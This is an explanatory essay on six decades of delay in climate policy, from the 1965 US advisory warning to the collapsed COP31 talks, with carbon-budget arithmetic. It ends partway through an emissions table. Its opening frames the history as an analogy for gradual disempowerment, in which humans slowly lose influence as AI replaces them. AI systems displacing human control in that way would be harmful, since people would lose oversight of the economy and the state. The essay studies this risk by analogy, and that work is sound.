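# Decades of delay in climate policy, and whether they would recur with AI-driven disempowerment

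## What does it mean for a correction to come too late?

Global warming comes mainly from carbon dioxide (CO2), which people release by burning coal, oil and gas and by clearing forests. In November 1965 a panel of scientists warned the US president, in the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), that CO2 from fossil fuels was building up in the air and could change the climate. Governments agreed on the first climate treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, in 1992. Total CO2 emissions were about 17.6 billion tonnes in 1965 and 28.3 billion tonnes in 1992, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026). They are on course for a record 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), which is roughly two and a half times the 1965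 level and one and a half times the 1992 level.

Some people who study AI look at this record because they fear gradual disempowerment, in which humans would slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. Societies have responded this slowly to CO2 even with good measurements and a treaty, so they might not notice and correct such a loss in time.

### Feedback, stocks and flows

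Expecting a society to correct a problem means counting on negative feedback, a loop in which the problem's growth triggers something that reduces it. When a room cools, for example, the thermostat turns on the heating and the room warms up again. "Negative" means only that the effect opposes the original change. Many such loops work without anyone making a decision. Others depend on a corrective response, which is action people take to reduce a harm they have noticed or been warned about.

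A feedback loop can push in the right direction but be too slow to help. Rocks, for example, weather faster when the air holds more CO2, and the calcium and magnesium they release bind CO2 into limestone. Over billions of years this has locked away most of the CO2 that volcanoes emitted. But in 1965 the President's Science Advisory Committee estimated that people were already producing CO2 from fuel about a hundred times as fast as weathering released those minerals. It also estimated that carbon stays in the air for something like a hundred thousand years before it ends up in rock.

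How much damage a slow response does depends on whether the harm comes from a flow or a stock. A flow is a rate, such as tonnes per year, and a stock is the quantity that has piled up. In a bathtub, the water coming out of the tap is a flow and the water in the tub is a stock.

Rain washes chimney soot out of the air within days or weeks, so the amount in the air depends almost entirely on recent emissions. If a city fits filters five years late, its residents breathe dirty air for five more years, and then the air clears. CO2 accumulates instead. Land and ocean have absorbed 49% of what people emitted over the past decade, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary from Australia's national science agency. The rest stays in the air, where the CO2 concentration is now 54% above its pre-industrial level.

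Cutting emissions slows the build-up of CO2 in the atmosphere but does not remove what is already there. In 2020, when governments shut down much of the economy to slow the Covid pandemic, fossil emissions fell more steeply than in any other downturn marked on CSIRO's chart, which goes back to 1960. Including land use, emissions fell by about 2.3 Gt, according to Open Climate Data. The atmosphere still gained about 18 Gt of CO2 that year, compared with 19.5 Gt the year before.

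People can in principle remove CO2 from the air, by planting forests or by using machines. But the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that the machines and other novel methods currently offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions per year. So a delay in dealing with CO2 has a lasting effect. If emissions of E tonnes a year go on for d extra years, the total that people have emitted is larger by E × d, and it stays larger even after the response has worked.

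### Five places to lose time

The response lag is the time between a usable warning and a measurable effect of the response. It has five stages:

1. *Signal.* Someone measures or predicts the harm well enough for others to act on it.
2. *Recognition.* People with the power to act accept that the harm is real and that they have to deal with it.
3. *Decision.* They commit themselves to a response, for instance through a law, a treaty or an investment.
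4. *Implementation.* The response happens on the ground. Utilities close coal plants, drivers buy different cars, farmers stop clearing forest.
5. *Physical effect.* The harm shrinks, or grows more slowly, by an amount that instruments can tell apart from natural variation.

Time lost at one stage is hard to make up at another. A parliament that votes within a month gains little if the power stations it wants to close keep running for forty years. The stages also overlap in practice because countries move at different speeds, and some were subsidising wind farms while others still disputed the science.

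The length of the climate lag depends on when one starts and stops counting. It has lasted 61 years so far if counted from the 1965 report, and 34 if counted from the treaty. The 1965 panel wrote that "we cannot make a useful prediction" of the size or nature of the climatic effects, so one can argue that a usable warning came only later. The end point is also open to dispute. Carbon Brief reports that total emissions grew by 1.7% a year in the decade to 2015 and by 0.3% a year in the decade after it, and someone who counts slower growth in annual emissions as a measurable effect could say that the response has begun to work. Temperature shows no such effect. Human-caused warming is still rising by around a quarter of a degree per decade, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*.

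### The price of waiting

We can estimate how much warming a delay causes from the extra CO2 it leads people to emit. The IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate research, concluded in its Sixth Assessment Report that warming rises almost linearly with the total CO2 people have ever emitted. Each 1,000 Gt of CO2 adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C.

The rule closely matches the IPCC's own historical figures. People emitted about 2,390 Gt of CO2 between 1850 and 2019, which by the rule should have caused 1.08°C of warming. The panel's estimate of the actual warming, up to the average of 2010–2019, is 1.07°C. Such a close match is partly a coincidence, because the actual figure also includes warming from methane and other gases and cooling from particles in polluted air, which partly cancel each other. There is little evidence on how well the rule would hold if people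 one day removed more CO2 than they emitted.

Because warming rises in a straight line with total CO2 emissions, temperature stops rising only when net CO2 emissions reach zero, whatever level it has reached by then. Each temperature limit also corresponds to a fixed total of CO2. The carbon budget is the part of that total that people can still emit before warming reaches the limit, for a stated probability and under stated assumptions about other pollutants. For an even chance of staying below each limit, CSIRO gives a remaining budget of 150 Gt for 1.5°C, 510 Gt for 1.7°C and 1,035 Gt for 2°C. These estimates are uncertain. IGCC, a separate yearly update of the main climate indicators, puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 130 Gt from the start of 2026.

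If the world puts off its response for five years and emits 43.3 Gt in each of them, it will emit about 217 Gt in total. By the rule, that adds about 0.1°C of warming, or 0.06°C to 0.14°C across the IPCC's range. The UN Environment Programme's figure for five years at current emissions is also around 0.1°C, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. This is more than the 0.07°C that the 150 Gt left for 1.5°C would add by the same rule. The delays also add up. From 1992 to 2026 the world emitted about 1,285 Gt, close to half of everything it has emitted since 1850, which amounts to nearly 0.6°C of warming.

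Emissions will not stop overnight, and those released during the decline also use up the budget. In the simplest case, emissions fall in a straight line from today's 43.3 Gt of CO2 a year to zero over T years. The total emitted is the area of the triangle under that line, or half of 43.3 times T. It equals the remaining budget of 150 Gt when T is just under seven years.

The same calculation works for earlier starting dates. We add the world's emissions since the chosen date to the 150 Gt, then work out how long a straight-line decline could have taken.

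| Decline begins | Emissions at the start (Gt a year) | Budget for 1.5°C at that date (Gt) | Years to reach zero | Cut needed every year (Gt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 28.4 | about 1,490 | about 105 | 0.3 |
| 2010 | 39.3 | about 850 | about 43 | 0.9 |
| End of 2026 | 43.3 | 150 | about 7 | 6.2 |

If emissions had started to fall in 1990, the decline could have lasted until the 2090s, with yearly cuts of about 1% of the starting level. A decline that began in 2010 would have had to finish in the early 2050s. Staying within the same limit today requires cuts of 6.2 Gt a year for seven years, each nearly three times the drop in the pandemic year. (Counting the 150 Gt from the start of 2026 would shorten the two earlier declines by two or three years.) The table was calculated with hindsight, using budget figures that nobody had in 1990, and it assumes that methane and the other pollutants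 would have changed as they actually did.

Emissions before and during cuts count against the same carbon budget. If emissions stay at E per year for d years and then fall in a straight line to zero over T years, the total is E × (d + T/2). To stay within a budget B, d + T/2 must be no more than B/E, the number of years the budget would last at today's rate. That is about 3.5 years for 1.5°C, 11.8 years for 1.7°C and 23.9 years for 2°C. Emissions average half of today's rate during the decline, so each year of delay shortens the time available for the decline by two years. For 1.7°C, the world has 23.6 years to reach zero if it starts cutting now. If it starts in five years, it has 13.6 years from that point.

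A correction comes too late for a given limit when the wait plus half the descent is longer than the budget would last. The total then passes the limit before the descent ends, which is called overshoot. Whether a correction is too late therefore depends on the limit. A response that begins ten years from now would miss 1.5°C and would leave an implausibly short descent of under four years for 1.7°C, but it would still have almost 28 years for 2°C.

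### When the problem grows in the meantime

All of these calculations hold emissions steady during the wait, but for most of the period since 1965 emissions were growing, which makes a lag more harmful. Something that grows at a steady rate g is larger by a factor of e^(g × lag) when the response takes effect, where e is about 2.718. At 1.7% a year and a lag of 30 years, the factor is e^(0.017 × 30), or about 1.7. Over the 27 years between the presidential report and the climate treaty, growth of 1.7% a year would give a factor of 1.58, and total emissions in fact rose by a factor of 1.60.

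After 30 years of growth at 1.7% a year, a programme sized for the problem at the time of the warning will cover only about 60% of it. When the harm comes from an accumulated stock, the growing flow will also have added to that stock throughout the delay. At the same growth rate, 30 years of emissions add up to about 39 times the first year's amount.

The formula depends on the growth rate multiplied by the lag. A problem that grows by 17% a year reaches the same factor of 1.7 in three years. After 30 years it is about 160 times as large, so a lag that makes a slow problem harder to correct can make a fast one impossible to correct. The rule is weak because growth rates change, and nobody knows at the time of the warning what they will be. If emissions kept growing at the past decade's 0.3% a year, total annual emissions would be only about 9% higher after 30 years. Cumulative emissions would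 still have grown by more than 1,300 Gt, enough for another 0.6°C of warming by the IPCC's rule.

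## How early was global warming foreseen, and who took notice?

The 61-year count starts with a warning in an appendix to the 1965 report of the President's Science Advisory Committee. A small group under the oceanographer Roger Revelle wrote the appendix, which had strong evidence about carbon dioxide but weak evidence about its effect on climate. Charles Keeling, a member of the group, had been measuring CO2 on a mountain in Hawaii since 1958. The concentration was rising by 0.23% a year, about half as fast as it would have if all the CO2 from fuel had stayed in the air.

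Revelle's group assumed that half of the CO2 released from burning fuel would continue to stay in the atmosphere. If the world kept burning fuel at the 1959 rate, by 2000 people would have released CO2 equal to 28% of the amount in the atmosphere in 1950. If fuel use grew by 5% a year, the figure would be close to 60%. Halving these figures gives the group's forecast that atmospheric CO2 would rise by 14% to 30% by 2000.

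Lavelle (2015), in *A 50th anniversary few remember*, sets this beside the actual rise between 1965 and 2000, which was 15.5%. That makes the outcome look as if it barely reached the range. But the group had added up emissions since 1860, and CO2 rose by about 29% between 1860 and 2000, near the top of the range. (Some of the increase came from cleared forests, which the forecast left out.)

The group could say much less about temperature. It calculated that 25% more CO2 could warm the surface by anything from 0.6°C, if the amount of water vapour (which also traps heat) stayed the same, to 4°C, if it increased as the air warmed. Today's best estimate for the same rise in CO2 is about 1°C. Temperature records did not settle the question. The world had warmed by about 0.5°C between 1885 and 1940, then cooled by about 0.1°C by 1960, although more than 40% of the CO2 from fossil fuels had entered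 the air in those last twenty years. The group concluded that climatic "noise" was at least partly masking any effect of CO2. It hoped that computer models would allow useful predictions within two or three years.

President Lyndon Johnson had already told Congress in February 1965 that fossil fuels were changing the atmosphere. His speech was mostly about dirty rivers, smog and roadside junkyards, and Lavelle recounts that three days earlier Johnson had promised the head of the car workers' union by phone that a more beautiful America would sell more cars. Revelle's group did not ask anyone to burn less fuel either. The main remedy it discussed was scattering reflective particles over the ocean, which would cost about $500 million a year for a 1% change in how much sunlight the Earth reflects. Physics Today's *Climate Science, 50 Years Later* (2015) quotes the historian Spencer Weart, who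 describes CO2 at this point as one item on a long official list, much of which seemed more pressing.

### A number for the warming

In 1977 another panel under Revelle, this time for the National Academy of Sciences, warned that the world could warm by as much as 6°C over the next century or two. Bennett (1977) reported in *NAS panel is concerned over atmospheric CO2 buildup* that the panel recommended extensive further study. That July Frank Press, President Jimmy Carter's science adviser, sent Carter a memo that described the threat as real and urged a policy "neither complacent nor panicky".

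*Between complacency and panic* (Henderson, 2020) traces this kind of language to the 1950s, when US officials were trying to manage public fear of nuclear war. By Henderson's account, it gave Press and his colleagues time. They doubted that they could curb fossil fuels soon and expected another decade of research to produce a scientific consensus that would justify doing more. A minority objected even then that waiting would make the problem harder to solve.

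The research produced a usable estimate of warming within two years. In July 1979 nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. *The Charney Report* (Nicholls, 2019) calls their work the first comprehensive assessment of climate change due to CO2. They asked only how much the world would warm if CO2 doubled and the climate then had time to settle. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979) starts from the direct effect of doubled CO2, which adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre. The warmer air then holds more water vapour, which warms it further. The group looked for anything that might cancel this, such as an increase in low cloud, and found nothing strong enough. The more realistic models gave 2°C to 3.5°C, and the group settled on 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

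The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was also 3°C, though four decades of research had narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C. Charney's group was less accurate about timing, because it relied on forecasts of fuel use. It wrote that CO2 would double by about 2030 if fuel use kept growing by 4% a year. Fuel use grew more slowly, and CO2 is still well short of doubling.

The group also saw that the ocean might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so a large change could become inevitable before anyone noticed it. The meteorologist Verner Suomi therefore warned in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

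But in the same month, Carter's government proposed an $88 billion programme to make liquid fuel from coal and shale, which emits more CO2 than ordinary oil. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) describes what followed. A few scientists protested, and the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had recently warned a US senator, Abraham Ribicoff, about CO2. Press, who had alerted Carter in 1977, now complained that a draft government report was raising alarm over hazards "so speculative and uncertain". In June 1980 Congress passed a law that set a target of two million barrels of synthetic fuel a day and also ordered the Academy to study the effects of CO2. Most of the study's funding came about a year late.

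An Academy panel under the economist Thomas Schelling made the case for waiting that spring: "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." This was a fair guess about the science, but it left out the time that governments and utilities would then need to act on what they had learned.

### Two reports in one week

In October 1983, two US government-funded studies came out two days apart. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?* (1983) tested whether limits on fossil fuels could slow warming over the next 120 years. The National Academy of Sciences' Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee, chaired by the physicist William Nierenberg, published *Changing Climate* (1983), which Congress had ordered.

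The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected warming of 2°C by about 2040 and more than 5°C by 2100, with seas rising by 48 to 380 centimetres. The Academy committee expected seas to rise by about 70 centimetres over a century and thought the climate's sensitivity to CO2 was probably below the middle of Charney's range. But they expected CO2 to double at similar times, around 2060 and 2070. Nierenberg summed up the Academy's position as "concern, but not panic".

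The EPA and the Academy gave similar policy advice, but officials and reporters heard opposite messages from them. Members of Ronald Reagan's administration called the EPA's report "unnecessarily alarmist", according to a Gizmodo interview with its main author, Stephen Seidel, and cited the Academy's volume as proof. The EPA found that only a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would make much difference. Even that would have cut the warming in 2100 only from 5°C to 3.5°C, and the agency judged it economically and politically impossible. It advised the country to prepare for a warmer climate and do more research. The Academy committee also wanted more research, including work on alternative fuels, and no change in energy policy for the time being.

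A comment from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also titled *Can we delay a greenhouse warming*, disputed the common view that the EPA's answer was "not much". It pointed to methane and nitrous oxide, whose role in the forecasts was still poorly understood. The Academy committee had also suggested that gases other than CO2 might be easier to tackle first.

### Why the warning came before the warming

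The Academy committee had a subgroup look for signs that CO2 was already changing the climate. The subgroup could not confirm any, because temperatures had fluctuated too much over the previous century, for reasons nobody could fully explain.

The warming signal was hard to find because natural variation could mask it. Each doubling of CO2 eventually adds about 3°C, so a smaller rise should add roughly 3 × log2(C/C0), where C is the new concentration and C0 the old one. By 1960 CO2 was about 7% above its level a century earlier, according to Revelle's group. That gives 0.3°C of warming once the climate has settled, and less before then. El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific) or a large volcanic eruption can shift global temperature by one or two tenths of a degree in a single year.

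By 1983 CO2 was about 22% above its pre-industrial level, and the same formula gives nearly 0.9°C. Thermometers showed only about half of that, partly because the ocean was taking up heat, as Charney's group had suspected. Burning coal and oil also released sulphate particles, or aerosols, which reflected sunlight and masked some of the warming those fuels caused. The quantity of these aerosols had grown quickly in the industrial boom after 1945.

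The early warnings therefore rested on physics and models. Scientists could measure how CO2 absorbs heat in a laboratory and how much its level in the air was rising, but they could not yet show that the climate had changed. An official who wanted to see the harm before acting would have had to wait until the 1990s.

### From Villach to a "discernible" influence

In 1980, scientists meeting in the Austrian town of Villach said it was too early to plan for controlling CO2. In 1985, scientists from 29 countries met there again and advised governments to consider a treaty, although nobody had detected the warming in the meantime. The advice changed because researchers now counted methane, refrigerant gases and other greenhouse gases together with CO2. The combined effect of all these gases could equal a doubling of CO2 as early as the 2030s.

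James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, went further on 23 June 1988, during a drought and a heat wave, when he told a US Senate committee that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. He argued that the world was about 0.4°C warmer than its average for 1951 to 1980, which was three times the typical year-to-year variation of 0.13°C. This comparison showed that the warming was unusual, but it could not by itself show that greenhouse gases were the cause, and 30 years is a short period for estimating how much the climate varies naturally. Many of Hansen's colleagues agreed with him about the danger but thought it was too soon to claim that greenhouse warming had been detected.

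The testimony had a large political effect. According to Northworks' *EPA's Draft Reports to Congress on Global Warming* (1990), Congress had already asked the EPA for two studies, one on the effects of warming and one on ways to limit it, and the agency circulated drafts in October 1988 and February 1989. By the end of 1988, two United Nations bodies had set up the IPCC, and the UN General Assembly had declared climate change a common concern of mankind.

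The IPCC's first report, in 1990, was more careful than Hansen. The panel was certain that human emissions were raising the amount of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the surface. If nothing changed, it expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C. (Over the next few decades the rate was nearer 0.2°C.) But the warming over the previous century, 0.3°C to 0.6°C, was still about the size of natural variation, and the IPCC thought unequivocal detection of human-caused warming was probably a decade or more away.

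A weaker version of that finding came five years later, in 1995, when the IPCC wrote that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." By then researchers were examining the pattern of temperature changes as well as the average. A brighter sun would warm the whole atmosphere, whereas extra CO2 warms the lower air and cools the stratosphere, the layer above it. Revelle's group had predicted this cooling in 1965, estimating that 25% more CO2 would lower the temperature at 40 kilometres by about 4°C. Models that included aerosols also matched the uneven pattern of warming over the continents better than models with greenhouse gases alone.

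### How well the old models did

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures observed between each projection's publication and 2017. Ten of the 17 agreed with the observations. In the 1980s, no one had yet been able to check such models, so a critic could reasonably have asked why governments should trust them.

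A projection can fail because its model of the climate is wrong or because its assumptions about emissions are wrong. To separate the two, the researchers also compared how much warming each projection showed for a given amount of extra heating from greenhouse gases and other causes. On that test, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 ran too warm, largely because he had assumed more methane and refrigerant gases than people went on to release. The warming it showed for a given amount of heating was consistent with observations.

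This is strong evidence that the physics was good enough to act on. It is only available in hindsight, however, since nobody in 1983 could have known which models would prove accurate. The 17 projections are also a small sample and share much of the same science.

### Experts, officials and the public

These three groups recognised the problem at different times. By 1979 most of the specialists agreed that more CO2 would warm the world, though they disagreed about how soon and how dangerous it would be. Some officials knew this too. Johnson had spoken of CO2 in 1965, and Press had written to Carter about it in 1977. At a U.S. congressional hearing in 1982, Representative James Scheuer warned that if the worst case came true, it would be too late to reverse the build-up. He too asked for a research programme. Governments did not take up the issue collectively until 1988.

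The public heard of global warming later still. When the EPA published its forecast in 1983, The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported it as the government's first warning of serious consequences, although the first had come in 1965. *Twenty Years of Public Opinion about Global Warming* (Nisbet and Myers, 2007) collected US polls in which 39% of people had heard or read of the greenhouse effect in 1986, and 58% had by September 1988, after Hansen's testimony and the drought.

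People who have heard of a problem may not understand how it behaves. In *Understanding Public Complacency about Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a short description of how CO2 builds up in the air. They then showed the students a curve of CO2 concentration rising slowly to 400 parts per million and levelling off by 2100, and asked them to sketch the emissions and natural uptake that would produce it.

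The concentration can level off only if emissions fall until they equal uptake. But 84% of the students drew something that broke this rule. Nearly two-thirds showed the concentration holding steady while emissions stayed above uptake. A common mistake was to draw emissions rising and then levelling off, like the concentration.

Anyone who makes this mistake is treating CO2 like soot and will think that waiting is safer than it is. Some of the errors may come from the odd task of drawing curves, although most of these students had a background in science, engineering or economics. The experiment also cannot show that the same mistake explains how legislators voted. But it suggests that many people who accept the science still underestimate how early a response has to begin.

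### The argument over the 1980s

The journalist Nathaniel Rich argued in *Losing Earth* (2018), which filled an issue of *The New York Times Magazine*, that the world came close to solving global warming between 1979 and 1989. He wrote that the science was clear, both US parties were open to action, and industry had not yet organised against it. The effort failed in November 1989, when the United States and a few other countries blocked a binding limit on emissions at a conference in the Netherlands. Rich concluded that it failed because people will not give up present comfort to spare later generations.

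Critics objected to both halves of this. Naomi Klein, in *Capitalism Killed Our Climate Momentum, Not "Human Nature"* (2018), blamed the free-market politics that was winning elections in those years. A history of US climate policy from the American Institute of Physics describes how funding for climate research, and the science itself, came under attack during the 1980s as the issue got caught up in battles between environmentalists and anti-government conservatives. Rich's own story gives a leading part to John Sununu, President George H. W. Bush's chief of staff, who distrusted the climate models and pressed the US delegation to refuse. Sununu's opposition is weak evidence about human nature, because it reflects the politics of one administration.

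The Academy's 1983 study is also disputed. In *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that its chairman, Nierenberg, had rewritten its conclusions to play down the physical scientists' concern, despite an emerging consensus for action. Nierenberg's son and colleagues went through the committee's papers and found no split between him and the physical scientists. All but two of the outside reviewers thought the draft struck about the right balance. One wanted it to be more reassuring, and the other wanted a stronger call for nuclear power. The family tie is a reason for caution, but the minutes and reviews they cite are specific, and the EPA's similar advice supports their account on policy.

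That evidence also counts against Rich's claim of a near miss, at least for the first half of the decade. Nierenberg and colleagues quote Weart as saying that in 1980 "nobody of consequence proposed to regulate CO2 emissions". Officials could hardly have come close to adopting a policy that their own scientific advisers were calling premature. The late 1980s support Rich better, since there was a proposal by then, but they also give Rich's critics a stronger case, because the proposal had identifiable opponents. The main industry lobby against climate limits formed in 1989, although Exxon had studied the problem privately since the late 1970s.

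### How many years went to recognition?

Strictly defined, the recognition stage of the lag began in 1979, when Charney gave the first warning with a defensible estimate of the warming, and ended in 1988, when governments took up the problem together. It lasted nine years, about a fifth of the 47 years since 1979.

Under a loose definition, recognition took from the 1965 report until 1995, when the IPCC found a human influence in the observations. That is 30 of the 61 years, or about half. This count favors the idea that late recognition caused the delay, because it includes three years after governments signed a climate treaty. Both counts also treat recognition as happening only once. In the United States it was partly reversed, and by the early 21st century opposition to regulating greenhouse gases had become obligatory for Republican politicians, according to the American Institute of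 Physics history.

Depending on the definition, 31 to 38 years of the lag came after governments had accepted there was a problem. Late recognition explains an even smaller share of the CO2 than of the years. If emissions rose evenly between the 1965 report and the 1992 treaty, the world released about 620 Gt in that time, roughly half of what it has released since.

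## What did countries promise, and how far have emissions fallen?

The first target for cutting emissions came within a week of Hansen's testimony in 1988. More than 300 scientists and officials from 46 countries met in Toronto at the end of June and called on the world to cut CO2 emissions by about 20% from the 1988 level by 2005. The target was not binding, but several governments, including Germany's, later set similar goals at home. In 2005 the world's fossil emissions were 34% above the 1988 level, according to Open Climate Data.

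Governments signed a legally binding climate convention in 1992. They agreed to stop the build-up of greenhouse gases before it became dangerous, but did not define "dangerous". Every country had to count and report its emissions. Rich countries and the former communist states of Europe also had to adopt policies aimed at bringing their emissions back to the 1990 level by 2000. The United States had refused anything firmer, and a country that missed the aim faced no penalty.

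Even if countries had fully kept their promise, they would have fallen short of the convention's goal, because the atmosphere was already gaining about 9.5 Gt of CO2 a year at the 1990 level of emissions.

The countries with this aim met it as a group, mostly because heavy industry collapsed in the former Soviet bloc. US emissions, though, grew by more than 10% between 1990 and 2000.

### Kyoto's binding limits

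In December 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which gave industrialised countries legally binding emissions limits. Together they were to emit about 5% less than in 1990, on average from 2008 to 2012. The European Union promised a cut of 8%, the United States 7%, and Canada and Japan 6% each. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level. China, India and other developing countries had no limits, because governments had agreed in 1992 that rich countries should go first.

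Countries received their limits as allowances, each permitting one tonne of emissions. A country got enough to cover five years of emissions at its 1990 level minus its promised cut. If it had emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised an 8% cut, it got 460 million allowances (5 × 92 million). If it then emitted 480 million tonnes over the five years, it had to buy 20 million allowances from a country with some to spare, or credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere. A country that still came up short would lose 1.3 times the shortfall from its allowances for the next period.

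This penalty only worked on countries that stayed in the protocol. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, so President Bill Clinton never asked it to ratify Kyoto, and George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Canada did ratify, but by 2011 its emissions were nearly a fifth above the 1990 level. Its environment minister put the cost of buying the allowances it lacked at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada gave notice that December, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the period ended.

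Kyoto also started late. It could take effect only after countries responsible for at least 55% of rich countries' CO2 emissions in 1990 had ratified it. Without the United States, reaching that threshold required Russia, which did not ratify until November 2004. The protocol came into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after it was adopted, and by then the world's fossil emissions had risen by 21%. A second round of limits, for 2013 to 2020, did not come into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

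Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that all 36 countries that took full part in the protocol complied with their emissions limits. Only nine needed other countries' allowances or credits to comply. Together, the 36 countries emitted about 2.4 Gt of CO2-equivalent a year less than their limits allowed (GtCO2e, a unit that also counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect). Much of this surplus came from Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours, whose emissions had collapsed before the protocol was written.

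The world's fossil emissions in 2012 were 52% above the 1990 level. Climate Change Tracker's *Human-Induced Yearly CO2 Emissions* attributes a major part of the increase in the early 2000s to coal in China, which had no limit on its emissions.

### Paris and the self-chosen pledge

Governments had planned to agree on a successor to Kyoto in Copenhagen in December 2009. A few dozen leaders wrote a short accord in the final hours, but several countries objected, so the conference only "took note" of it. The accord invited each country to write its own target into an appendix, an approach that later replaced Kyoto's. It also set a 2°C limit on warming, and rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020, a goal they met two years late.

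The Paris Agreement of December 2015 turned this into a permanent system. Its parties aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country has to submit a national pledge every five years, make it stronger than the last one, and report on its progress, but it does not have to meet its pledge. A committee can look into a country that fails to submit or report, but it has no power to punish. The parties also review their collective progress every five years and are supposed to take the result into account in their next pledges.

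Under Kyoto, governments negotiated emissions limits, and a country that exceeded its limit broke the law. Paris lets each country choose its own target, and a country breaks the law only if it fails to follow the required procedure. In a non-binding opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice said that this choice is not completely free and that a pledge has to reflect a country's highest possible ambition. The softer Paris system came into force in under a year and covered nearly every country. Its designers hoped that publicity and the example of others would lead countries to pledge more in each round.

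A country that chooses its own target can choose an easy one. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist and a lead author on the UN Environment Programme's yearly report on pledges, says that many countries need stronger policies to meet their targets. Those on track have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce. As with the surplus in the former Soviet bloc, meeting a target is therefore weak evidence of how much a country did to cut emissions.

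### The failure at Antalya

The parties to the convention meet every year at a conference known as a COP. Decisions there need consensus, so a few countries can block the rest. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, the parties agreed for the first time in a main political text to move away from fossil fuels. COP31, in the Turkish city of Antalya, was supposed to focus on carrying out such decisions, but it ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without a main text. Paul (2026), in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31*, calls COP31 the longest UN climate conference ever.

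COP31 was the first COP since 2009 to end without an overall agreement. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) attributes this to oil exporters. It says a group led by Saudi Arabia that included Russia refused any mention of fossil fuels. The final draft gave a large role to capturing CO2 from smokestacks and removing it from the air, which some observers saw as an attempt to keep burning fossil fuels. More than 130 parties, including the EU, the UK and many developing and island states, then refused to adopt the draft.

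In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for the collapse. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the move away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries were ready to accept the draft despite its weak terms on money. They dispute the figure of 130, saying that several negotiating groups representing more than 100 developing countries did not support the EU's demand. One developing country also called the demand hypocritical because European countries were making deals for African gas.

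The convention has 198 parties, so the figures of 130 countries on one side and more than 100 on the other can both be right only if they measure support for different things. They may, because the European figure covers countries that rejected a text with no mention of leaving fossil fuels, while Chatterjee and Kung describe opposition to a specific roadmap for doing so, which Brazil had started as a voluntary project the year before. A government could want the text to mention leaving fossil fuels and still oppose the roadmap. Neither account is neutral, as one comes from an EU institution and the other relies heavily on unnamed negotiators. But in both accounts, the EU and its allies insisted that the text mention fossil fuels, and other countries refused.

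The collapse did not change anyone's obligations under the Paris Agreement. The parties adopted separate decisions on finance, adaptation and help for workers and regions that depend on fossil fuels. They failed to agree on the work programme for cutting emissions or on what future pledges should contain, and both go on the agenda for the next session.

### The United States leaves

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first exit took effect on 4 November 2020, and it rejoined on 19 February 2021. President Donald Trump ordered the second exit on his first day back in office in January 2025. Withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN receives a country's notice, so the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026.

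On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved without opposition. The one-year rule applies too, so the exit cannot take effect before January 2027. Leaving the convention matters more than leaving the Paris Agreement because only parties to the convention can belong to the agreement. A later president would have to rejoin both, and American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate would have to vote on the convention again.

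The third step was domestic. On 12 February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, together with its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. Under the Clean Air Act, the finding had required the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles, and it had become the basis for federal greenhouse gas rules more widely. The agency argued that the act gives it no power to regulate vehicles to protect the global climate. Health and environmental groups sued the same month. A court could restore the finding, or a later administration could make a new one, though that would take years of rule-making.

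Climate Action Tracker, an independent research group that rates national climate policies, gave the United States its lowest rating, "critically insufficient", in its October 2026 assessment, *USA*. The group's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) calculates that removing the US pledge and net-zero target adds 0.06°C to 0.07°C to warming by 2100. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) gives about 0.1°C. These estimates leave out any effect on other countries, which might do less if the largest historical emitter does nothing.

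### Emissions beside the promises

The table shows CO2 emissions in five years that matter for the promises.

| Year | Why it matters | Fossil CO2 (Gt) | Land use (Gt) | Total (Gt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
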